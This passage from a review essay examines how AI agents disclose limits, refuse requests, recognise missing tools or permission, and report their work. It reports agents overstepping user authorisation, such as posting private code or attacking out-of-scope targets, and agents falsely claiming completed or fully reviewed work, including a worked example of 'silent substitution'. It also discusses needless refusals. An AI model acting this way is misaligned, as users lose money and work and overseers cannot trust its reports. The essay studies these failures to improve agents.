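The finding that people only partly absorb an accuracy figure should also apply to agents, because it concerns beliefs about how often a system works, whatever the system does. People will probably also follow an agent's confidence labels if the labels appear before it acts. They may follow them even more closely than Fregosi and colleagues' participants did, because those participants had worked out their own answers first and could compare them with the AI's, while someone who delegates a booking usually has no answer of their own to compare.

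The effects on satisfaction are less likely to carry over. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They often tolerated imperfect results, but objected when the agent took irreversible or publicly visible actions that they had not authorised. An accuracy figure wouldn't prepare users for such actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that an agent can pass its developer's tests and still let the user down by doing the task in a way they didn't expect. Disclosure for agents should therefore cover what they will do without asking.

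Help that adapts to users' trust may be the hardest kind to transfer to agents. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned the right answer after every problem, but many of the new agent users in Shome and colleagues' study did not notice when the agent had failed.

### A field trial

A company with a booking agent could test disclosure directly by assigning users at random to four groups for several months:

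1. One group would use the product without any warning.
2. Another would see a general warning with every request.
3. A third would see the agent's success rate for unusual trips, but only when they asked for one.
4. The last group would see a neutral message of the same length at the same moments, to separate the effect of the information from the effect of a pause.

The company would record how often people delegate routine and unusual trips. As Blanchard and colleagues advise, it would also record separately whether users doubt a result, whether they try to check it and whether checking reveals the error. A short survey would measure beliefs and satisfaction.

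A good warning would reduce delegation of unusual trips much more than delegation of routine ones. If users don't check the agent's work, handling an unusual trip themselves saves them 38 minutes on average, while handling a routine one takes them 8.8 minutes longer than delegating it. But routine trips are nine times as common, so if the warning cut delegation of unusual trips by ten percentage points, a fall of about five points for routine trips would cancel the benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in routine delegation from 90% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 700 users in each group.

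When a user decides not to delegate a trip booking, nobody learns whether the agent would have succeeded. With the user's permission, the company could run the agent on the same request, stop it before payment and have someone judge the result.

The trial should last several months because users may also get used to a specific warning. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, which asked people about hypothetical situations, likewise calls for studies that follow users as they experience successes and failures. If users in the third group gave accurate estimates in the survey but still delegated unusual trips without checking them, more information probably wouldn't help, and the company would do better to require a check before payment.

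## How the wording and frequency of refusals affect users

A refusal also discloses a limit of the agent when users want something done, and it reaches people who never open a help page. If users learn from a refusal what is outside the agent's scope, they will stop sending it similar requests and keep delegating the tasks it does well. If they are only annoyed, they may rephrase the request or give up on the agent. Most researchers have asked people how satisfied they were with a refusal, which measures annoyance better than learning.

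### Right answers, wrong answers and no answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, split 599 Americans into five groups and showed them an AI system's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One question was whether American lawyers may lie for their clients. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare a correct and a false answer to each question, so different participants could see a correct answer, a false one or a refusal for the same question.

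| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals | Satisfaction with refusals (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 | |
| Few refusals, no reason given | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Few refusals, with a reason | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Many refusals, no reason given | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Many refusals, with a reason | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

The basic refusal was a single sentence saying that the system could not answer. Two groups also read a reason, either that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

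In every group, satisfaction averaged about 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for false ones, both well above the averages for refusals. Participants could partly tell the two kinds of answer apart, and rated the false ones about 0.8 points less accurate. But accuracy ratings averaged 3.5 out of 5 across all answers, so the false ones must have averaged about 3.1. Participants didn't knowingly prefer falsehoods, since many probably thought the false answers were at least partly right.

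Users can be dissatisfied with a refusal and still approve of it. At the end of the study, participants mostly agreed that refusing is more ethical than risking false information (4.12 out of 5). They were neutral on whether they would rather have some answer than none (3.03).

Giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when the system refused twice. When it refused four times, the rise was only 0.18 points and not statistically significant. Without a reason, the number of refusals made no difference to satisfaction. The benefit of giving reasons may have shrunk because they were stock phrases that the researchers had assigned to questions arbitrarily. A participant who read that the system had found conflicting information about two unrelated questions still couldn't predict which question it would refuse next. The result may not apply to reasons that describe a real and stable limit,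 such as an agent's lack of access to a user's bank, which would be informative every time.

Even when refusals were few and came with a reason, average satisfaction over all 18 replies was slightly lower than in the group without refusals (3.21 compared with 3.38), though the difference was only just significant. Participants' overall opinion of the system (trust, competence and usefulness) did not differ significantly between the five groups. People can therefore dislike particular refusals without thinking much less of the system, at least over a session of about 17 minutes.

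Nahar and colleagues also found that refusals did not make a system's other answers more credible. Participants who saw refusals rated the remaining answers as no more accurate, and the system as no more confident in them, than participants who saw none.

Participants were right not to trust the system more. In every group, exactly half of the answers it gave were false, so refusing some questions did not make its remaining answers more accurate. If it had refused four of the nine questions it would otherwise have got wrong, nine of its remaining 14 answers (64%) would have been correct. Developers are trying to build systems that refuse mainly the questions they would get wrong, but we can't tell from this experiment whether users would notice the difference.

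### People who dislike uncertainty

In psychology, "need for cognitive closure" means a desire for definite answers and discomfort with ambiguity. Before the questions, participants rated how well six statements described them, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Nahar and colleagues expected people with a high need for closure to dislike refusals more than others did, because a refusal leaves the question unanswered.

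Answers scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals, regardless of a person's need for closure. But people with a high need for closure (one standard deviation above the average) were worse at telling correct answers from false ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need (one standard deviation below). People with a high need also rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did, while people with an average or low need showed no significant preference.

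These differences are modest, but they are a reason not to let users' preferences determine how often an agent refuses. The users who most like an agent that always attempts the task may be the least likely to notice when it goes wrong. Nahar and colleagues suggest keeping the same standard for everyone and changing how the system communicates uncertainty, for example by giving these users a fuller explanation or a clearer next step.

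### How a refusal is worded

Research on refusal wording began with chatbots that often declined requests in identical phrases. Wester and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, ran one study on refusals caused by technical limits and another on those caused by policy. They compared a brief refusal without a reason with three longer styles, called factual, diverting and opinionated. People found the brief refusal the most frustrating and least useful, and generally liked the diverting style.

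In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) added a style that participants preferred to any outright refusal. Each of the 480 participants sent eight prepared requests to chatbots and rated the replies, giving 3,840 rated query-response pairs. The requests sounded harmless, but participants were given a motive for each one. For instance, someone asking for experiments with household chemicals might be a science teacher or might want to hurt people. The table compares each kind of refusal with a full answer on seven-point scales.

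| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | How far the chatbot seemed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 | −4.18 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 | −3.39 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 | −3.13 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 | −1.34 |

Partial compliance lowered users' satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Zheng and colleagues recommend it to keep users engaged without giving them dangerous details, especially when a chatbot can't tell what someone intends.

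In this study, however, partial compliance means a deliberately vague reply that never mentions holding anything back. Such a reply to the request for chemistry experiments might explain that household substances react differently depending on the conditions, without naming an experiment. Unlike users who receive the open kind of partial compliance discussed earlier, participants were not told what was missing, yet they rated the vague replies at least as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. Transparency ratings are therefore a poor way to find out whether users know about a limit.

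A vague report from an agent could leave the user believing that a payment has gone through when it has not, which is more serious than the time a reader wastes on a vague answer about chemistry. Because partial compliance was popular in this study, developers should be careful with it in agents and insist that agents show users which parts of a request they left undone.

The motive participants were assigned had almost no effect on their ratings overall. Their ratings depended most on whether the reply matched their expectations, which fits the idea that early disclosure could make refusals easier to accept. But participants rated the match after reading the reply, and liking a reply may lead people to say that it met their expectations. They were also acting out the malicious motives, so the study provides little evidence about how people who have such motives behave.

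Refusals that offer something else can also hide the reason for refusing. To describe such differences, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, developed a taxonomy with three layers:

1. The action: whether the model does all, part or none of what the user asked, regardless of what it says it is doing.
2. The rationale: whether it gives no reason, claims that it is unable, cites its rules, or calls the request wrong.
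3. The wording: whether the refusal is explicit or implied, and whether it comes with extras such as an apology, criticism of the request or an alternative.

In a sample of 3,200 replies from 16 models to harmful requests, 70% of refusals called the request wrong, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited rules and only 1% claimed inability. Nine in ten refusals were explicit. Apologies fell from over 90% of refusals in OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 to between 0 and 4% by early 2026. More than half of all refusals offered help with something else, and 39% provided an alternative.

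An agent running ordinary errands would give a very different mix of rationales, because most of the requests it has to decline aren't harmful. It would cite a missing tool far more often than 1% of the time. The taxonomy would also need two more rationales, lacking the user's permission and being unsure what the user wants, to cover the four reasons for refusing described earlier. Li and colleagues studied only what models write, so their study doesn't show which rationale leads people to trust the model less, drop the request or rephrase it. The taxonomy's first layer is especially useful for agents because it separates what the agent did from what it reported.

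### The incentive that ratings create

Users' dislike of refusals can also make models refuse less often. Developers often ask people which of two replies they prefer and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer a wrong attempt to a correct refusal, the language model can learn to make the attempt.

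Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better reply. Normal replies won 36% of the time, refusals on technical grounds 16% and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. Normal replies won less than half the time because voters can declare a tie. Against a normal reply, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. Refusals did better when they were detailed and addressed the user's particular request, or when the request clearly involved something like illegal activity.

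Technical refusals are the closest to those of an agent that lacks the means to do a task, so such agents may face the milder penalty. But these votes exaggerate how unwelcome a justified refusal is, because a voter who sees one model refuse and the other answer has some evidence that the refusal was unnecessary. The votes do not record whether the answer was correct.

The ratings collected by Nahar and colleagues fill that gap, because the researchers knew which answers were false. In the group that saw few refusals with reasons, a correct answer earned 3.77 points of satisfaction, a false one 2.99 and a refusal 1.91. If a model has a chance p of being right, answering earns it an average of

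2.99 + 0.78p,

which is more than 1.91 even when p is zero. A model trained only to maximise these ratings should never refuse. Nor would it help to refuse at exactly the right moments. If the two refusals had replaced two false answers, instead of one false and one correct answer, average satisfaction would have been about 3.26, still below the 3.38 of the system that never refused.

Automated tests can have a similar effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests which count only correct answers encourage models to guess. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and a refusal score 0, guessing can gain a point but never lose one.

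The obvious remedy is to make errors cost something. Suppose training gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then pays on average if p − (1 − p)λ is above zero, which means that

p > λ / (1 + λ).

In the delegation example, an unchecked success saves the user 10 minutes and a failure loses a net 110. A reward that matched the user's interests would set λ at 11, which gives the same 92% threshold as before. User ratings like those above correspond to a negative λ, because they reward a failed attempt more than a refusal.

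Methods such as the one proposed in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) penalise wrong answers and treat declining as a proper option, but choosing the penalty is difficult. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a small language model on school mathematics problems. Initially, about 70% of the model's answers were right. With a penalty of about 3, answering scores better than declining only when accuracy is above 75%. The model soon passed that threshold and kept answering 94% of problems. With a penalty of about 9, the threshold is 90%. The model's accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in another, and in both it stopped answering.

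Training must also penalize needless refusals. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that removing the penalty for declining answerable questions made its model best at refusing unanswerable ones and explaining what was missing. However, the model also refused many more answerable questions, and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. Developers who want fewer wrong attempts therefore have to decide how many useful ones to give up.

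Training may not favor the refusals that users prefer. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge, and found that they often scored vague partial compliance lowest of the four kinds of refusal. Several gave flat refusals the highest score when the user's motive was malicious, but two of the reward models ranked full compliance first even for openly harmful requests. The nine language models in the study rarely gave vague replies by default.

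Zheng and colleagues regard this as a mismatch that developers should correct, because users prefer partial compliance. For agents, though, a low score for vague replies seems desirable. It would be better to reward agents for doing part of the task and stating what they left undone. The study did not include replies of this kind for the reward models or participants to rate.

### Five replies to one request

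Suppose an assistant can read and edit its user's calendar but has no connection to their bank. The user notices an $84 charge from a gym they left months ago and asks the assistant to dispute it. The assistant can't do this, and it could respond in any of these ways.

| Type of reply | What the assistant writes | What the user can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Bare no | "I can't help with that." | This request failed, for an unknown reason |
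| No with a reason | "I can't dispute the charge because I have no connection to your bank." | Other banking tasks will fail too, but calendar tasks should still work |
| No with redirection | "I can't do that, but you can dispute the charge in your bank's app." | Where to go for this task |
| Partial compliance | "Here is a draft letter to your bank. I can't send it, so the dispute hasn't started yet." | Which part is done and which part is left |
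| Silent substitution | "All done! Your gym dispute is set for 10 a.m. tomorrow." | Something false: the assistant has only added a reminder |

When the assistant refuses without giving a reason, the user has to guess why. If they think it considers the dispute dishonest, they could become resentful. If they think it needs more details, they would retype the request with the date and amount. If they think it can't handle anything complicated, they might be put off using it to arrange meetings.

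Giving the reason for a refusal helps more with later requests, because the limit it describes covers many tasks. From the reason, a user can infer that the assistant also won't be able to pay a credit card bill or check a balance. Redirecting the user helps more with the current dispute, but a user who reads only that reply might still ask the assistant to pay the bill next week. A reply can do both in one sentence, such as "I have no connection to your bank, so you'll need to dispute the charge in its app."

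The partial reply saves the user some work and prevents a misunderstanding about the rest, but it has a less obvious risk. If the developer tested the assistant only on calendars, nobody knows whether it writes good letters to banks, and a user who is pleased to have a draft may send it without checking. The assistant could comply more modestly, and stay within its scope, by adding a calendar reminder to contact the bank.

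With silent substitution, the user believes that a dispute is under way. They may dismiss the reminder the next morning, miss the bank's deadline and lose the $84. Until then, they will probably be the most satisfied of the five users and the most likely to give the assistant another banking task. Developers' rules against quietly doing less than the user asked address this case. The vague style that participants liked in Zheng and colleagues' study would be almost as unhelpful here, because a few sentences on how disputes generally work would leave the user unsure whether the assistant was about to file one.

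The replies also differ in how easily a company can guarantee they are true. Ordinary software can check whether a bank connection exists, so the assistant can give that reason without judging its own abilities. A claim that it found "conflicting information" is much harder to verify.

### Testing refusals of actions

In the studies described here, participants rated text replies to factual questions or to requests that might be harmful. None of the studies used an agent that was asked to do something outside its scope, and participants had no consequences to deal with after the reply, such as a charge to dispute.

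People may be more tolerant of an agent that holds back from acting. In *Assistant or Actor?*, students' wish to approve the agent's work averaged 4.65 for an email task and 2.50 for a recommendation, which they could ignore. They also trusted the agent less with the email (3.10 compared with 3.95). This suggests that people judge an agent's restraint differently when the result is hard to undo, although wanting to approve an email isn't the same as welcoming a refusal to send it.

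A suitable experiment could give people a working calendar assistant, a simulated bank account and a list of errands, one of which is the $84 dispute. The researchers would assign each person at random to one of the five replies and then let them carry on with the other errands, choosing each time whether to use the assistant. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, offer a useful guide to the timing of the measurements. From a survey of 53 people and 16 interviews about refusals in mental health support, they concluded that users experience a refusal in stages, starting with what they expected beforehand and ending with what they do afterwards. The experiment would need to cover the same span:

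- **Before the request:** which errands participants think the assistant can do.
- **Just after the reply:** how satisfied they are, why they think the assistant declined, and whether they believe the bank has received a dispute.
- **Their next step:** whether they rephrase the request, dispute the charge themselves or drop it.
- **Later errands:** how often they delegate calendar tasks and banking tasks.
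- **The outcome:** whether the bank receives the dispute before the deadline, and how satisfied they are once they know.

Asking about satisfaction twice matters because opinions may change. Tang and colleagues' respondents, a mix of users and mental health professionals, rated the long-term effects of refusals as more helpful than the short-term effects (4.07 versus 3.49 out of 7), but they were mostly judging scenarios rather than reporting their own experiences over time. In the calendar experiment, satisfaction with silent substitution should fall sharply when participants discover that the bank never heard from them.

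The best way to measure whether people learned anything from a refusal is to look at the errands they delegate afterward. The figures in this table are invented to show how the results might look.

| First reply | Calendar tasks delegated afterwards | Banking tasks delegated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (comparison group) | 80% | 60% |
| Bare no | 60% | 30% |
| No with a reason | 78% | 10% |
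| Silent substitution | 85% | 75% |

A bare refusal halves the number of banking tasks that people wrongly delegate, but it also deters them from delegating a quarter of the calendar tasks that the assistant would have done properly. Subtracting the fall in calendar tasks delegated from the fall in banking tasks delegated gives a score of 10 points for a bare refusal and 48 for a refusal with a reason. Silent substitution scores −10 because it increases delegation most for banking tasks, where the assistant is useless.

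The frequency of refusals needs a separate comparison. One version of the assistant would decline only errands it would have got wrong, and another would decline the same number at random, with the same wording. Participants would see after each errand whether it had succeeded. If they came to rely more on the selective version for the errands it accepted, they would be trusting it more because of which errands it declined, which Nahar and colleagues' participants had no reason to do.

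## Whether agents recognise requests they cannot or may not carry out

The assistant in the gym example can explain why it won't dispute the charge only if it detects that it has no connection to the bank. New users in Shome and colleagues' study complained that agents didn't know their own limits. Other researchers have tested more directly whether agents recognise when they lack the means (ability) or the permission (authority) to act. An agent that overlooks a missing tool usually fails the task or invents an answer, but one that overlooks a missing approval may well succeed in spending the money.

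### Tasks with a missing tool

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, turned ordinary test tasks into impossible ones in three steps:

1. They collected 2,327 tasks in which the agent has a fixed list of tools, so that it can't find a substitute elsewhere.
2. They had three models attempt each task, and identified the tools that every successful run had used.
3. They removed those tools.

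Suppose three runs successfully book a flight. One uses search, a calendar and payment, another search, a seat map and payment, and the third only search and payment. The researchers would remove search and payment because all three runs used them. This method produced 1,036 tasks. Two people checked a sample of 283 and judged 94.7% of them truly impossible. In about half of the others, a remaining tool could do the same job as a removed one, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

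Cheng and colleagues then gave the tasks to nine models. They told each model to check first whether it had the tools it needed, to stop and name what was missing if it didn't, and not to use its own knowledge instead.

| Model | Impossible tasks recognised (average of four collections) | Customer-service tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.3% | 32.7% |
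| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.1% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 42.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.1% | 2.8% |

When instructed to look for impossible tasks, even the best model missed almost a quarter of them. All but one of the models did worst on the customer-service tasks, which involve long conversations and many dependent steps and are the closest to the errands people give agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most possible tasks but recognised fewer than half of the impossible ones.

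The most common failure was giving a final answer without calling any of the required tools, which happened in 91 of the 100 wrong continuations that Cheng and colleagues examined. They treat these answers as correct and suspect that the models had memorised the public test tasks. But the number of correct answers they report for each model equals its total number of wrong continuations, and they also describe those runs as ending in failure, so we can't tell how many answers were right. Either way, the user would receive an answer that looks as if the model had used the tools to find it.

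Some of the other failures seem more forgivable, because the user may still learn from the reply that the agent lacks a tool. The largest Llama 3.1 model tended to offer partial answers or suggestions instead of stopping, and one Qwen model listed outside services that the user could try. The test counts such replies as failures unless they clearly state that the task can't be done.

Splitting the work between two models appeared to help a great deal. A "planner" lists what the task requires before an "executor" calls any tools. Qwen3.5-122B recognised 42% of the impossible tasks when working alone and 97% when planning for GPT-OSS-120B. However, Cheng and colleagues tested these pairs only on impossible tasks, so a pair that refused everything would have scored 100%. They also don't report how often single models wrongly stopped. Running the same tasks with the tools restored would have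 shown how often both the pairs and the single models stopped when they could have continued.

Newer models are better at noticing when they obviously lack a tool they need. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A missing tool is harder to notice when the agent needs it only late in a task, such as at the eighth step of a booking.

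### Constraints that agents leave out

An agent can also have the relevant information and not pass it on. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, give the example of a customer who wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order. The shop can cancel only whole orders. In one run, the agent explained this and the customer decided to keep the order. In another, the agent had to write a private note before each step. It noted what the customer wanted and what it needed to confirm, then asked for the reason for the cancellation. The customer confirmed without learning that the other items would go too. (Another language model played the customer.)

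The private note doesn't mention the rule about whole orders, so the agent may never have realised that the rule applied, although Li and colleagues present this as an agent that thinks without telling. Their main experiment also suggests that the agents often hadn't identified the missing fact. They took 214 failed runs in which GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1 had written private notes, rewrote the agent's last message before it first changed the customer's records, and let the conversation continue.

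| What the rewritten message added | First change corrected | Task eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words without new information | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| Content from the failed run's private notes | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Missing information from a successful run without notes | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Content from the private notes of a successful run | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Showing the agents' notes to the customer helped no more than padding did, which suggests the agents were not knowingly withholding the missing fact. Supplying the missing information nearly doubled the share of first changes that were corrected, but almost nine in ten were still wrong, and final success was barely higher than with padding. The missing information was most often a rule or a correction of something the customer had misunderstood.

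Requiring private notes lowered success on retail tasks for four of the five models tested, including GPT-5, which fell from 74.8% to 69.6%. Adding a short instruction to disclose relevant facts before asking for a decision raised GPT-4o's success with notes from 52.3% to 57.6% across retail and airline tasks, about what it had achieved without notes or the instruction. These models are now old, but the instruction is easy to try with any agent.

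### Acting beyond the user's authority

An agent may have a working tool but lack permission to use it for a given action, so it has to judge whether it may. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* with 286 tasks. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as completing it, and which actions would exceed the user's permission. In one, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completed the task by reporting the right fix, but it had first posted the user's code in a forum reply, which the user hadn't authorised.

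The team from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina started with 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. They created the other tasks by changing the setting, stakes or pressure on the agent in those cases. The simulated environment always offers a permitted way to finish the task but doesn't block the forbidden one. A simulated user answers questions and rejects proposals for forbidden actions, but never warns the agent unprompted.

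Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, which supply a model's tools and standing instructions. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs.

| Model | Exceeded authority | Range across six set-ups | Completed the task | Asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 10.5–19.9% | 95.7% | 43.2% |
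| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 15.7–21.7% | 95.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 16.8–21.3% | 83.1% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 19.2–26.6% | 94.8% | 30.0% |

The set-up made almost as much difference as the model. Agents overstepped at nearly the same overall rate with higher reasoning effort (19.1%) as with low effort (19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). They overstepped about as often when the forbidden action caused direct harm as when it didn't. Training agents to resist attacks and avoid obvious harm therefore doesn't seem to be enough to keep them within a user's instructions.

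Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one, because every task in their test is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped. A request to sort a spreadsheet presumably carries less risk. On the other hand, the test misses any forbidden actions that the researchers did not list in advance.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may ask more often when the limits are clearer. Only 99 of the 1,315 runs in which an agent overstepped included a question before the first forbidden action, so the user had no chance to object in the other 92%.

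Explicit rules seem to help. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask for approval. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorised or otherwise unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the remaining difference between the two models must come from something other than the policy, such as training.

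The card also includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Astra simulated hacking challenges. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Its reasoning often considered what was in scope before it went ahead anyway, so recognising a limit on authority isn't the same as respecting it. (Astra also often suspected that the environment was simulated, and it may behave differently in a real one.)

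Agents can also misjudge whether they have permission. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those models, a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 is accepting claims of authorisation that it can't verify. An agent with this weakness might pay an invoice because the sender of an email claimed that the finance director had approved it.

### Reports of work that didn't happen

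An agent that misses a limit at the start can still tell the user afterwards that it failed, but many agent reports are wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one session, an agent said it had fixed a database error, but its new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The user discovered this only after restarting the server and seeing the same error.

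The team also studied cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted the problem. About 69% of these claims overstated success. Resolving each case took an average of 4.3 more user messages and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. Problems that users don't notice do more harm than these.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents admit to leaving work unfinished. They planted defects in collections of files, then asked twelve models to review the files and explain what the review covered. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of the 1,140 runs.

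| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened without mentioning it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

In 988 runs, the agent didn't report any unopened files, but it had opened every file in only 366 of them (37%). The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding reviews because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to short tasks.

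The main developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the common, mostly low-severity forms of misbehaviour in its internal coding work. In a test designed to provoke misleading reports, GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement, but users can't work out from a ratio how often they will receive a false report.

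According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic also measures false claims of completion in its recent cards and acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its helper agents without checking them. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, though "pressure" here means instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

Results for one model can vary widely between tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog citing Anthropic's model card, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Fable 5 gave a misleading account in 40 of 100 runs. The most likely explanation is that the reviews were long and tedious, so finishing them was much harder than claiming to have finished.

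### How false reports distort what users learn

A user who is slow to change their mind will eventually reach the right conclusion if the evidence is accurate. False reports corrupt the evidence itself. In the earlier example, a user who is 80% confident in an agent sees it succeed at five of ten tasks, which should lower their estimate to 0.65. Suppose instead that the agent presents four of its five failures as successes, and the user doesn't check. The user counts nine successes, and Bayes' rule gives

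(8 + 9) / (10 + 10) = 0.85.

The user has reasoned perfectly and become more confident in an agent that fails half the time. More experience makes this worse. If an agent succeeds at a share s of its tasks and passes off a share h of its failures as successes, its apparent success rate is

s + (1 − s)h.

The apparent success rate here is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the user's estimate approaches 0.9 as the number of tasks grows. Another agent that succeeds 70% of the time and admits every failure would look worse, so a user who tried both would probably choose the one that succeeds less often.

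Developers can make the same mistake during training. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The researchers suggest that such training might also explain their own results, but they didn't test this.

### How much recognition would be enough

For refusals to be a dependable signal, users need to be able to assume that an agent can do whatever it accepts. Suppose a share u of requests is beyond the agent's ability. If it recognises a share r of these and never declines a task it could do, the share of accepted tasks that are impossible is

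u(1 − r) / (u(1 − r) + 1 − u).

With the costs used earlier, accepting an agent's work without checking it is the best policy only if no more than about 2% of the work is wrong. The table shows how many impossible requests the agent must recognise to meet that standard.

| Requests beyond its ability | If it never fails at the others | If it fails at 1% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 79% |
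| 10% | 81% | 90% |
| 30% | 95% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 recognises 76.5% of impossible tasks, which would be enough only for someone who rarely requests them. New users need an agent with a higher recognition rate than experienced users do, because they mostly guess at what it can do. The table assumes that every impossible task the agent accepts ends in an error that nobody catches. The required rate would be lower if the agent honestly reported its failures. If GPT-5.5 admitted failure on half of the impossible tasks it attempted, the effect would be similar to recognising 88% of them at the start.

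Users also need to know that a refusal means the agent can't do the task. Suppose one request in ten is impossible and the agent recognises 90% of those. If it also declines 5% of the tasks it could do, a third of its refusals are mistakes. If it declines only 1% of the tasks it could do, about one refusal in eleven is a mistake.

No similar standard would make it safe to rely on an agent's judgement of its authority, because one unauthorised payment or deletion can do far more harm than losing 120 minutes. For such actions, automated checks of connections and approvals are safer.

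## Whether users notice an agent's mistakes while supervising it

When an agent fails to detect its limits, its user is often the last person who can stop the mistake. In the earlier delegation example, checking the work of an agent that succeeds 85% of the time is worthwhile only if the user catches more than about 56% of its errors. Researchers have measured the share of errors people catch in several settings, and most of the results are below that threshold.

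### Taking part in the plan and the work

People might notice more of an agent's mistakes if they help to do the work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as changing an alarm or repaying a credit card, and then carried it out in a simulation. One group could edit the plans, another could correct each action before it ran, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan and each result.

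Three of the six plans were flawed, but participants trusted them almost as readily as the others. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, only 3–21% distrusted each flawed plan, while 81–97% trusted each sound one. Participants in all four groups were right about half the time, about as often as if they had trusted every plan. Editing the plans therefore did not improve calibration, and correcting the actions did not help people judge the results.

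The effects on the work itself were mixed, as the success rates show.

| Task | No involvement | Corrects actions | Edits plan | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Change alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (sound plan, often badly executed) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

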